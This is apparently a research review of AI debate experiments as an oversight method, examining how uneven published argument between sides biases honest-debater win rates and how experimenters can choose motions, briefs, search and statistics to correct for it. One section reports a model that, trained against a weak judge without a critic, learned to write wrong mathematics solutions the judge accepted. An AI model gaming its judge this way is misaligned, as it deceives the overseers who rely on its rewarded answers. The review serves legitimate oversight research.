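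Judges were right in 63.2% of sessions before debate and 70.1% afterward. In consultancy, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both groups of judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a later account of the work, reports in its abstract that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across COVID-19 and climate claims.

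The true side probably has more published argument behind it on most of these claims. Scientists, health agencies and fact-checkers have written at length about the pandemic, and GPT-4o was probably trained on much of this writing. Each claim's label also depends on a journal article that argues for the true side. If the reference sources included that article, the honest debater had the best evidence from the start. The 70.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to debates on questions with no published literature.

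The advantage may not apply to every claim, for example the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. A model's training data probably contains far more about whether masks work at all than about this comparison, and general arguments for masks could even help the debater who denies the claim.

The consultancy sessions give a rough idea of how well GPT-4o could argue for falsehoods. The consultant changed the judge's mind in 74.7% of the 83 sessions where it contradicted a judge who was wrong, and in 50.7% of the 140 where it contradicted a judge who was right. The false side clearly had persuasive things to say. The 24-point difference could come from the truth of the claims, from better published coverage of the true side, or from the judges, since people who start out wrong may be less sure of their answers. Rahman and colleagues selected judges by their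 beliefs and screened the claims for telltale wording, but neither step balances the arguments that the debaters can recall.

### Little-known technologies

In 2026, Carro and colleagues instead chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and the imaging of black holes. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false, and Claude Opus 4.5 debated both sides. The experiments with human judges produced 507 judgments. In each condition, about half the judges began with the right general belief about the technology, such as that controlled nuclear fusion has happened on Earth, and half with the wrong one.

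Balancing the judges in this way stops a widely shared belief among them from deciding the result, but it doesn't change the debaters' material, which was probably very one-sided. The researchers based each true statement on a reliable source, such as NASA. They made up the false statements, so nobody else can have published a direct case for them. One true statement is that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, set a record by producing 59 megajoules of energy. The false alternative is that it never generated any plasma. Opus 4.5 could have drawn on many reports of the record but none of the invented failure. *q* is therefore close to 1 in the formula for the bias, (2*q* − 1)*d*, so the honest win rate includes almost all of *d*, the advantage that coverage gives.

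Honest debaters won only 57.6% of debates before human judges. Although the judges had improved significantly, that win rate alone is hard to tell from chance, because it matches 53 correct verdicts out of 92, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%. In consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

One possible reason is that recalled evidence helps little when the judge can't check it. If one debater cites the real record and the other invents a failed test, a judge who has never heard of the experiment has little basis for choosing between them. Khan and colleagues warned about this when they explained why their debaters needed verified quotations. The false side could also borrow from related arguments. Many people have written that practical fusion power is far away, and a debater can use this to support a false statement about one machine. So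 *d* may be small even when the coverage gap on the exact statement is large.

With model judges, the judge's own belief affected the verdict far more than the debate did. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from the right general belief, the honest side won 93% of debates. When they instructed it to start from the wrong one, the honest side won 8%. The average of about 51% is close to an even split only because it combines two groups in which the judge's starting belief almost settled the outcome in advance.

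The researchers acknowledge that the true facts were probably in the models' training data, and use this to explain why uninstructed model judges were so accurate before any debate. The debaters presumably had access to the same facts. However, the researchers don't report how often Opus 4.5 itself would have picked the true statement, which would have been a simple first check.

### Code, visual puzzles and mathematics

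Two other studies from 2026 avoid most of the problem because the debaters argue about an answer that a model has just written. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The tests used 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test in which a solver must work out the rule behind a set of coloured grids.

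The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, judges scored about 14 to 16 points higher when they heard both the proposer and the critic than when they heard only the proposer, although the gain in one of these pairings was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. Hearing the critic made no significant difference in the other two pairings. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions.

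Nobody can have published an argument about whether a newly written program contains a mistake. No debater has to defend an assigned falsehood, and a critic who thinks the solution is right can say so. Uneven published argument for two fixed answers is therefore not a plausible explanation for the gains. Memory could still make the critic look better at reasoning than it is, because the models may have read solutions to old contest problems, and a critic that remembers one can compare it with the proposer's program.

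Bias from uneven published argument is even less plausible in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where a model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers.

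These percentages measure how often the solver's final answer matched a reference answer, not how often a debater won, so an advantage for one side can't inflate them directly. The problems came from a private dataset, and Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on problems they had left out of training. The original model may have seen similar problems before, but the forum defence works well here because every training method started from that same model and so had the same advantage.

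The table rates how exposed each experiment is. The second and third columns are judgements based on the experiment's design, and the last column lists the most relevant check the researchers made.

| Experiment | Could the debaters have learned arguments for these answers? | Does coverage probably favour the true side? | Most relevant check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | Very unlikely | No | Judge's accuracy without the story or a debate |
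| Arnesen and colleagues, hidden stories | Very unlikely | No | Removed test stories that appeared in training transcripts |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, closed tasks | Yes for exam questions, no for invented puzzles | Usually, where there is any coverage | Judge's accuracy without a debate; probably no thorough check for leakage |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | Yes | Yes | Judges' beliefs |
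| Carro and colleagues, 2026, little-known technologies | Yes for true statements, only indirectly for false ones | Yes, strongly | Judges' beliefs and accuracy before the debate |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, code and puzzles | No, though they may remember solutions | Not applicable, since neither side is fixed | Debater's and judge's accuracy when solving alone |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, mathematics | Very unlikely | Not applicable, since neither side is fixed | Accuracy on problems left out of training |

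## Choosing motions and supplying material to reduce the bias

An experimenter can prevent some of the bias before any debate by choosing motions carefully and controlling what the debaters read. Competitive debating has long experience with choosing motions. The National Federation of State High School Associations (NFHS) organizes the choice of each year's motion for policy debate in American high schools, and its *Policy Debate Topic Selection Handbook* lists eight criteria. Three of them are relevant to coverage. A topic should sustain a year of debates without repetition, have plenty of material that students can find without a large library or special databases, and be balanced, so that ideally neither side has a significant advantage.

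Anyone who proposes a topic has to show that it meets the criteria. NFHS's *Topic Paper Criteria/Outline* requires a variety of arguments for each side, suited to debaters of different styles and levels. NFHS's *Guidelines for Debate Topic Report Authors* also require a paragraph on the balance between the sides. Reviewers comment on the draft, and delegates question its authors before voting. An AI experimenter can do something similar by writing the best arguments for both sides of each candidate motion and asking a colleague to look for gaps. This takes perhaps a few hours per motion and eliminates motions on which one side has almost nothing to say.

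But a motion can pass this test even when a model has seen far more argument for one side. Suppose there are 200 good sources for one side and 5,000 for the other. A human team has months to prepare, so it can find the best 20 of the 200 and study them. A model without search can't prepare this way, and will probably recall more from the larger literature. Human teams also argue both sides over a season, so a somewhat lopsided motion is still fair to every team, although swapping sides doesn't remove the advantage of the better-covered side.

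### Selecting motions with a small coverage gap

The most direct remedy is to measure the coverage gap for a large pool of motions and keep only those with a gap near zero. If the measurements are accurate, neither debater has much more published argument to recall than the other. The judge's prior can still favour one side, even when the arguments look balanced.

In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 controversial issues from ProCon, a website that publishes arguments on both sides. The collection had 517 arguments in favour and 498 against, a difference of about 2% of the total. They asked nine models for their position on some or all of the issues, many times and in neutral wording, without showing them any arguments. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time. On 21 issues, including whether golf is a sport,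 all five models that answered the full set leaned heavily towards the same side. Experimenters should therefore check which side the models already favour, as well as the number of arguments.

Strict selection also discards most of the pool. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) collected 52 motions, had two expert debaters rate how polarized each was, and kept the 13 less polarized ones. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes a filter that removes one-sided topics, technical topics and any question with an objectively correct answer. This filter makes sense for a study of opinions, but it would remove every motion on which an honest win rate can be measured.

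Factual motions with equal coverage of both sides are atypical. Many will be recent disputes or obscure details, because people usually write more for one side once a well-known question is settled. Even without bias from uneven coverage, the win rate on such motions may be a poor guide to how debate would perform on ordinary factual claims.

Measurement error makes the selected motions less balanced than they look. Suppose the true side has an average gap of 0.40 across the whole pool, and half of the variation in measured gaps is error. If the real gaps and the errors both follow bell curves, motions with a measured gap of 0 will have an average real gap of about 0.20. Many of them look balanced only because the error cancelled out the real gap. Measuring the selected motions again by a different method would reveal the imbalance.

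### Crossing truth with coverage

For factual motions, it's usually better to include ones with large gaps in coverage and make the gaps cancel out. The experimenter chooses motions so that the true side has better coverage on half of them and the false side on the other half. This sets *q* to 0.5, so the win rates of 75% and 45% in the earlier example average to an unbiased 60%.

It also helps to include equal numbers of true and false motions, in case the judge tends to favour whoever supports a motion. Dividing the motions both by whether they are true and by which side has more published argument gives four groups.

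| | True side probably has better coverage | False side probably has better coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Motion is true | Smoking causes lung cancer. | A member of the Stanford prison experiment's research team urged a guard to be tough. |
| Motion is false | The MMR vaccine causes autism. | Stretching before exercise greatly reduces muscle soreness afterward. |

The motions in the right-hand column are hard because the honest debater has less material to draw on. The claim about stretching is a common misconception. Trials have found little effect on soreness, but many fitness guides recommend stretching anyway. The Stanford motion comes from an overturned finding. For decades, textbooks presented the guards' cruelty as a spontaneous response to their role, until researchers drew attention to a recording of a member of the experiment's team coaching a guard.

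These placements are guesses, and an experimenter would have to measure the coverage of each motion. A famous misconception often belongs on the left, because many people have written to debunk it. The vaccine motion could belong on the right in a collection with many anti-vaccine pages.

After a finding is overturned, the balance of published argument also shifts toward the newer finding over time. Doctors used to advise parents to keep peanuts away from infants at high risk of allergy. In 2015, a large trial showed that eating peanuts early greatly lowers the risk. Most of the advice available to a model trained soon afterward might still have been the old kind, but current models have had a decade of newer writing to learn from.

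The experimenter should pair each easy motion with a hard one that has a gap of similar size in the opposite direction, preferably on a similar subject, because a large gap outweighs a small one.

Good hard motions are scarce, and their answers are less certain. In the example, honest debaters win 45% of debates on hard motions. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong. The debater labeled honest in those debates is defending a falsehood with worse coverage and wins only 25% of them, so the measured rate falls to 43%. The experimenter should have a specialist confirm the answers, especially to questions that researchers have only recently settled.

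Rahman and colleagues used a checklist to select their COVID-19 claims. Each claim needed a plausible false version, a reliable source to verify it, and no stylistic clues to the answer. It also had to be realistic, suitable for testing prior beliefs, and unlikely to go out of date. None of these criteria concerns how evenly published argument is divided between the two sides, so an experimenter would need to add one that does.

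*Confirmation bias* (2025) recommends testing oversight methods on cases where the judge starts out wrong. The hard motions can also serve this purpose, because the judge will often start out wrong when the false side has better coverage. Carro and colleagues tested such cases in 2026 but didn't vary which side had better coverage. A larger experiment could vary both the judge's starting belief and the coverage, to separate the effect of a judge's mistaken belief from that of a debater's lack of material.

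### Motions about new events, invented settings and unpublished texts

Another approach is to choose motions about events that took place after the model's training data ends, because the model can't have read any arguments about them. For example, the motion could be that a congestion charge introduced in some city last month has reduced traffic there.

This removes arguments about the particular event, but familiar arguments still apply. The debaters may know a lot about earlier congestion charges, and the literature on them may favour one side. *Argument Invention from First Principles* (Bilu, Gera and colleagues, 2019) showed how widely old arguments transfer. It defined 37 classes of stock argument, each with a pair of opposing claims. The class about black markets, for example, applies to banning organ sales and to banning pornography. The classes were built around 100 motions, and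 annotators matched 85% of 589 motions collected later to at least one class.

Human debaters do rely on such arguments. Bilu and colleagues asked annotators whether the speakers in 184 recorded speeches had made the stock claims that fitted the motion. Even with the three most general classes of claim excluded, annotators found at least one stock claim in 62% of the speeches, though it was usually implied rather than stated. Every class has a claim for each side, so these results don't show which side benefits more, but they do show that some of the arguments on a new motion with a familiar theme will have been made before.

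Motions about new events also require the experimenter to supply the basic facts, wait until the answer is known, and replace the motions when newer models arrive. Competition motions are poor candidates because organizers want subjects already in the news. NFHS asks authors to write their reports two years before the final debates on a topic, which gives the arguments plenty of time to reach a model's training data.

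Invented settings stay useful longer if the experimenter keeps them private. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a fictional universe with 8,780 named star systems, guilds and creatures, which a program created by filling in templates from random tables. No model can have read about them. However, a list of founding dates gives debaters nothing to argue about, because they need evidence that supports more than one interpretation.

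Language models can write richer settings, but they may reproduce familiar patterns. *FictionalQA* (2025) instructed a model to imagine events unlike anything on the internet and to avoid science-fiction staples such as time travel. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) bases its fictional entities on real reference records, which makes them realistic but could bring in real-world associations. Borrowing a setting from published fiction is worse because models have probably read about it, as *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) warns.

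The detective stories that Liu and colleagues used are a better model for the content of a case. Each story has a known culprit and a fixed set of evidence that points to more than one suspect. For each of the two suspects in a debate, the researchers prepared two reasons to think the suspect guilty and two to think them innocent. The debaters could interpret the evidence differently but could not add facts.

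An experimenter can improve on this by writing each case in two versions, changing only the one or two clues that determine the culprit. Suppose a ship sinks, and either the captain or the cook is responsible. If training on stories makes models more likely to judge captains guilty, this bias helps the honest debater when the captain is the culprit and hurts them when the cook is. Using both versions equally often should roughly cancel the effect.

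The motion should concern what happened in an invented case, such as who sank a ship, rather than a policy. A debate about whether an invented guild should ban a drug would let debaters reuse the published argument that bans create black markets.

Unpublished texts work in much the same way and avoid the leaked answers that now affect QuALITY. Their subjects should also be unfamiliar, because debaters given an unpublished report on a well-known supplement could still use what they had learned about that supplement.

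These methods come closest to testing whether truth helps when there is no literature. But the results may reflect how well debaters use a small set of evidence more than how they handle a broad real-world question. Writing cases and checking that each has only one right answer also takes time.

### Rewording the motion

Negating half the motions does not balance coverage within each debate, because it only swaps the two sides' labels. In the free-bus example, 300 documents favoured free buses and 100 opposed them. If the motion becomes "Cities should not make buses free", the coverage gap changes from 0.50 to −0.50, but the debater arguing for free buses still has 300 documents to draw on. On a factual motion, negation turns a true statement into a false one, but the honest debater still defends the same answer with the same material.

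However, rewording the question can cancel a judge's tendency to favour "yes" or "no". *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) measures this tendency by asking models about the same proposition in opposite wordings. On plain questions, models favoured "no" by 0.11 on average, although the size varied widely with the model and language. With a tendency of this size, a judge that would otherwise choose an answer 60% of the time would choose it 49% of the time when "yes" stands for that answer and 71% when "no" does, which still averages to 60%. Reversing the order of the options does not have the same effect, so the experimenter should vary both the wording and the order.

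Using both wordings would also help to explain a pattern that Triedman and Shmatikov found. When given no arguments, all five models that answered the full set leaned towards the "pro" side on more than half the issues, and one did so on 78.8%. The models might prefer positive statements, or the "pro" positions might be better covered in published writing. If a model still prefers the same policy after the motion is reworded, the phrasing doesn't explain the preference.

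Negation can also make models less accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports 52.3% accuracy on a test of reasoning about probability when questions used words such as "incorrect" and 33.6% when they used phrases such as "not correct". Stating both answers positively is safer, for example "Cities should make buses free" and "Cities should keep charging bus fares".

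Carro and colleagues did this in 2026 with some of their technology questions. One question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They also required each debater to give a consistent account of the technology, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise use ambiguous wording and make much the same claims as each other.

### Giving both debaters equal briefs

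A brief is a set of arguments and evidence that a debater receives before the debate. Equal briefs give both sides material to start with. Giving both debaters the same document may instead help only one side, as the expert explanations did in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

For the free-bus motion, each brief might contain six arguments of about 80 words, each with one specific figure or example, and a reply to every argument in the other brief. The experimenter should shuffle the arguments, since Triedman and Shmatikov cite research in which larger models favoured evidence that came later.

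Giving both sides the same number of arguments is easy but does little by itself. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) gave models between three and seven arguments for one side of a question and found no consistent relationship between the number of arguments and how often the models changed their answers. Each question had its own set of arguments, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of adding arguments on the same question. Arguments taken from a different question were less persuasive, which suggests that the content matters.

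A single argument can outweigh several others. When Triedman and Shmatikov gave Llama 3.1 405B only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, its output opposed the law every time. After they added one argument in favour, its output opposed the law 6.7% of the time.

Quality is harder to match because, on a factual motion, the true side's arguments may be better partly because they are true. If the experimenter strengthens the false side's brief until both briefs are equally convincing after careful checking, there may be no advantage from truth left to measure. A reasonable compromise is to match how plausible the arguments look before anyone has replied to them. Raters who don't know the right answer can compare the two sides' arguments, and the experimenter can also match length, clarity and type of source. The debate then tests whether the false side's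 arguments remain convincing once the other side replies.

Rebuttals need the same treatment. If the true side's brief contains a decisive reply to every argument and the false side's contains only vague replies, the experimenter has already done the honest debater's work. The experimenter could instead supply arguments without rebuttals and let the debaters find the flaws themselves. This is closer to what debate is meant to test, but rebuttals that the debaters recall can then affect the result more.

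Briefs add to what a model has learned without erasing it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) notes that models often rely on prior knowledge even when it conflicts with the text they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reviews several studies that measured how often this happens. In one, models kept their learned answer 47% of the time after reading a passage with a different one. In another, models given fluent opposing evidence followed the text 96% of the time. In a third, models given 50 to 100 passages relied on memory less than 3.6% of the time.

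Those experiments asked for a single answer, whereas a debater can use both its memory and its brief. The experimenter can tell debaters to use only the arguments in their briefs and check the transcripts for others. Even then, a debater may explain a familiar argument better or foresee more of the replies to it. The judge also keeps its prior view of the motion. For each of the five models that answered Triedman and Shmatikov's full set, there were some issues on which even one-sided arguments didn't change its position.

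Briefs are still worth using, because an experimenter can randomly assign the better brief to either side and test whether better material raises that side's win rate. But debates with briefs measure how well models use arguments that someone else found, and may understate the benefit of a debater that can find its own.

### Debaters that search the web

Search makes a debater less dependent on memory and gives it access to recent events, but it also brings back the imbalance in what people have published. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, built a debating system in which one component searches for material and others plan, write and review the speeches. The system first takes the motion itself as the search question and breaks it into narrower queries. The results are stored for the rest of the debate, so whatever the search engine ranks highly can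 shape the whole case.

Other systems search for support for their own side. The one in *R-Debater* (2025) retrieves material for its assigned stance from a stored collection of arguments. This helps a debater avoid reading only the opponent's case, but a search can't find arguments that nobody has written. The side with less published argument is at the greatest disadvantage when its debater has to rely on search results. For example, the debating prompt in *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) supplies evidence for a counter-argument of at most 60 words and restricts what the model can base its arguments on.

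The experimenter can control the search results instead of leaving them to the search engine. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested this with 210 controversial questions. They added accurate but one-sided documents to a search collection, up to seven for each of 42 topics, and asked models to answer using five of the search results. Scores range from −1, when every answer opposed the position in question, to 1, when every answer supported it. The table shows the scores for Claude Opus 4.8 with seven documents added per topic.

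| How the five documents were chosen | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five results | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Top five, with an instruction to weigh both sides | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Five results with varied content | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Two supporting, two opposing, one neutral | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| The same quota, with the instruction | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The quota reduced the imbalance much more than the instruction did. Choosing documents with varied content was less reliable, because five different documents can all support the same side. The scores come from single answers, not debates, so they measure the effect of search results on a model's stance rather than on win rates.

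The quota also can't be met unless the search finds enough documents of each stance. The system looks through the first 50 results, and if it still can't fill the quota, it uses the highest-ranked documents left over, whatever their stance. The quota is therefore most likely to fail on the motions with the worst coverage gaps. The software that classified the documents also mislabelled at least one of the five for about a quarter of the questions. With only a few dozen motions, a person can check every document.

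For a debate experiment, the simplest solution is to search once, build a balanced set of documents for each motion, and give the same set to both debaters. This is somewhat less realistic, since real debaters could search for replies during the debate. Any test of live search should be a separate condition, with every query and result recorded. Live search is unsuitable for older public test questions, because a debater could find the answer or even a transcript of an earlier debate.

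### A recommended order of choices

For factual motions, the experimenter should make these choices in order:

1. Decide whether the result needs to apply to questions with no published literature. If it does, use private, newly written cases with hidden evidence, and write each case in two versions with different right answers.
2. If the experiment needs real propositions, collect many more candidates than it will use, from several sources, and have specialists confirm the answers.
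3. Measure the coverage gap and the models' priors, then fill the four cells with motions whose gaps are similar in size. If there aren't enough hard motions, use fewer easy ones.
4. State both answers positively, swap sides, and balance the order of the answers and speeches.
5. Run the debates first without briefs or search. Then add equal briefs or a balanced set of documents as a separate condition, to see how much the supplied material changes the honest win rate.

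Contested motions have no known answer, so the experimenter can't use the four cells, and it matters more that the coverage gap is small. The experimenter should first choose motions with a small gap, then drop those on which the models almost always take the same side before any debate. This would remove some of the moral dilemmas that Carro and colleagues used in 2025. Their pool included low-ambiguity cases, and they note that one side of such cases may be intrinsically easier to defend.

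The next step is to word both positions positively and tell the judge how to treat the burden of proof. Zhang and colleagues told their human judges that the burden was equal for both sides. Equal briefs should be part of the main experiment, since there is no group of hard motions to offset the easy ones. Running some debates without briefs is still useful for comparison. If a side wins 70% of debates without briefs and 55% with them, the briefs have removed most of its advantage, though the remaining 5 points could come from better arguments, the judge's prior or material the debaters retain from training.

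## Testing results for a coverage effect and adjusting the win rate

After the debates, the experimenter has to work out how much of the win rate comes from coverage. A sensible order is to test whether either side of a motion has an advantage, rule out other causes such as speaking order, test whether extra material changes the result, and only then adjust the honest win rate.

### A test for side advantage

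Debate tournaments already have a test for the first step. Tabbycat is a program for running tournaments, and Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* explains how it checks whether a motion was balanced. It starts by assuming that both sides win equally often, then uses a chi-squared test to measure how far the results depart from that. If one side wins *A* debates and the other wins *B*, the statistic is

χ² = (*A* − *B*)² / (*A* + *B*)

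In 24 debates, a 17–7 split gives a chi-squared statistic of 4.17 and a 16–8 split gives 2.67. The University of South Carolina's table *Upper tail probabilities of chi-squared distributions* lists the 5% threshold as 3.84, so only the 17–7 split is significant at that level. But the chi-squared test is an approximation. An exact calculation shows that a fair motion would produce a split at least as uneven as 17–7 in 6.4% of cases, so 17–7 is borderline and a stricter experimenter would want 18–6.

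A motion that doesn't reach the threshold isn't necessarily fair. If one side would win 60% of debates in the long run, a set of 24 has only about a 19% chance of reaching the threshold. To detect a true 60–40 split 80% of the time, an experimenter needs about 194 debates:

((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 194

Tabbycat also grades motions by the strictest significance level they reach. Penn APDA's *Motion Statistics* (2025) shows Tabbycat's labels for the five preliminary rounds of an American student tournament. The chi-squared values in the table are calculated from the wins.

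| Motion | Wins for and against | χ² | Tabbycat's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in poorer countries is better for animal welfare | 7–25 | 10.1 | Imbalanced at 1% level |
| Regret the rise of Pentecostalism in Latin America | 21–11 | 3.1 | Imbalanced at 10% level |
| Oppose the idea that children take after their parents | 11–19 | 2.1 | Imbalanced at 50% level |
| Support militaries' growing use of AI | 13–19 | 1.1 | Imbalanced at 50% level |
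| Regret the decline of wokeism | 14–17 | 0.3 | Probably balanced |

The label "imbalanced at 50% level" is weak evidence that a motion is unfair, because a fair motion would produce a split as uneven as 13–19 more than a quarter of the time.

In an AI experiment, the wins should come from self-play or from debates with a side swap, so that a difference in skill isn't mistaken for a side advantage. If the honest side wins 20–4 on a factual motion, the motion is badly unbalanced by Tabbycat's standard, but that side may be winning because it is right. An experimenter who dropped every unbalanced motion would discard the honest side's clearest wins and push the honest win rate towards 50%.

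### Many motions and repeated debates

False alarms become more likely when an experimenter tests many motions. If 24 motions are all fair and each has a 5% chance of failing, there is a 71% chance that at least one will fail. Holm's correction reduces this risk by using stricter thresholds. The smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05/24, the next below 0.05/23, and so on. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies this correction to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

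One combined test is enough to check whether the set contains any unbalanced motions. The five chi-squared values in the table add up to 16.8, well above the 5% threshold of 11.07 for five motions. At least one of the motions was therefore probably unbalanced, most likely the animal welfare motion.

*Exploring the Impartialities of Debate Motions in High School Parliamentary Debate Tournaments* (Kobayashi, 2022) compared the two sides' win rates on 24 motions, using 540 rounds from six tournaments in Japan. Win rates differed widely on some motions, and Kobayashi identified four traits that partly explained why the affirmative side struggled. But the study had only about 22 rounds per motion. A motion then needs a 16–6 split to pass the 5% threshold, so a study of this size will miss most moderate advantages.

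A longer record can also separate a bias in the format from a bias in the topic. Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer assembled an open dataset of college Lincoln-Douglas rounds and used it to test for both overall and topic-specific side biases over twelve years, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. In AI debates, if the side supporting the motion wins 55% of debates on every motion, the likely causes are the speaking order, the burden of proof or a judge that tends to agree with the motion. Coverage is a more plausible cause when the advantage varies across motions with the coverage gap.

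Models can produce thousands of debates cheaply, but repeated debates on one motion are not independent evidence about motions in general. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of debates per motion, and ρ measures how similar the results on the same motion are. With 20 debates on each of 50 motions and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 debates are worth about 208 independent ones. The margin of error is then about 7 percentage points rather than 3. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions could triple the standard error on real tests of language models.

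Repeats are still useful for studying a single motion. If the same two models debate free buses 194 times, the chi-squared test can show whether one side has an advantage with those models, that judge and those instructions, but not whether the advantage would persist with other models. Each repeat needs to be a new debate, because having a judge read one transcript 194 times mostly measures the judge's consistency.

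Adding new motions usually reduces the variance of the honest win rate more than repeating debates on the same motions. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Answering each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and even unlimited repeats reduce it by only two thirds, whereas doubling the number of questions halves it. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, just to get steadier results. At a lower temperature, honest debaters might win every debate on a motion they would otherwise win 70% of the time, which hides the uncertainty without removing it.

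### Speaking order, labels and the judge's prior

To remove the effect of speaking order, the experimenter has to test each motion with each side going first. If the yes side wins 66% of debates when it speaks first and 74% when it speaks second, its side advantage is the average, 70%, and speaking second adds 4 points to that average. When debaters speak at the same time, the experimenter can just swap their speeches in the transcript, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026. When they take turns, the experimenter has to run a new debate, because the second debater has already read the first one's speech.

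The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how differences between stories can be mistaken for an effect of speaking order. It used only four stories and fixed the order within each one. Human judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without deliberate manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the two stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% on the two where it spoke second. The last two stories had the same speaking order but still differed by 22 points, as much as the overall gap between the true side speaking first and second.

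Six model judges read the same four unmanipulated debates while the researchers were preparing the materials. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second, the opposite of the human pattern. Twenty-four verdicts are far too few to settle the matter, but the reversal is another reason not to assume that speaking order caused the difference.

Labels can also affect a verdict. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, judge debates from Debate.org. In a balanced set, GPT-3.5 chose the side supporting the motion 61% of the time when that side spoke last and 33% when it spoke first. It also preferred whichever side the prompt listed second, and the label "B" to "A". With the labels "1" and "-1", its preference for "-1" outweighed the advantage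 of speaking last. Even after the researchers shuffled the labels and positions, GPT-3.5 favoured the side supporting the motion.

Newer judges have similar problems, though their size depends on the task. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of models judging legal arguments, found a significant preference for one position in eight judges.<br>

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that reversing the order of the parties changed individual verdicts in ways that a steady preference couldn't explain. By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured a position bias of at most 0.04 across five models on general chatbot answers, but a bias towards certain writing styles of 0.10 to 0.76. An experimenter should therefore record the length and formatting of the speeches as well as their order.

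Examples in the judge's instructions are another source of bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge on answers to questions about videos. When most of the example verdicts were "yes", the judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. Examples that were mostly "no" had no such effect. If a debate judge behaves the same way, a prompt whose examples are mostly wins for the supporting side could give that side an advantage on every motion.

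The judge's prior is harder to rule out. The experimenter should ask the judge for a probability before each debate, using both wordings of the motion, and look at motions where the answer is close to 50%. If the better-covered side still wins most of those debates, the judge's prior is unlikely to be the main reason.

Another option is to balance the judges' starting beliefs. In 2026, Carro and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 91.8% of the time before a debate and 91.3% after it, so debate appeared to have no effect. When they instructed half the judges to start from a correct general belief and half from a wrong one, debate raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. Most of the gain came from judges that had started out wrong. A belief from an instruction may be easier or harder to change than one learned in training, so this method is useful alongside measuring the judge's own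 prior, but doesn't replace it.

Coverage can also affect the win rate by shifting the judge's prior, so the advantage that remains on motions where the judge is neutral is closer to the effect of coverage on the debaters alone.

### A randomized test with briefs

The most direct test for a coverage effect is to change the material the debaters receive and see whether the verdicts change. The experimenter uses the measured coverage gap to identify the poorly covered side of each motion, then runs the motion under three conditions in random order: no briefs, equal briefs for both debaters, and a brief only for the debater on the poorly covered side.

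The table shows invented results for the better-covered side. It wins 70% of debates without briefs in both columns, but for different reasons.

| Who gets a brief | If the other side lacks material | If the judge's prior is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 70% | 70% |
| Both sides | 55% | 70% |
| Poorly covered side only | 45% | 61% |

The third condition isn't enough by itself, because a good brief may help any debater, whether or not it was short of material, so the better-covered side's win rate falls in both columns. The second condition is more informative. If both debaters get equal briefs and the gap narrows, the brief must have helped the poorly covered side more, as expected if that side was short of material. A fourth condition, with a brief only for the better-covered side, would check this directly.

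The test may not rule out other explanations. A brief may reduce a model's reluctance to argue its side, or the poorly covered side may have received the better brief. Strong evidence on both sides may also make the judge rely less on its prior. Blind ratings of the briefs help check for differences in quality. To address the other two explanations, the experimenter can add a condition in which debaters get a text of the same length with only neutral background, and can compare motions on which the judge starts out neutral.

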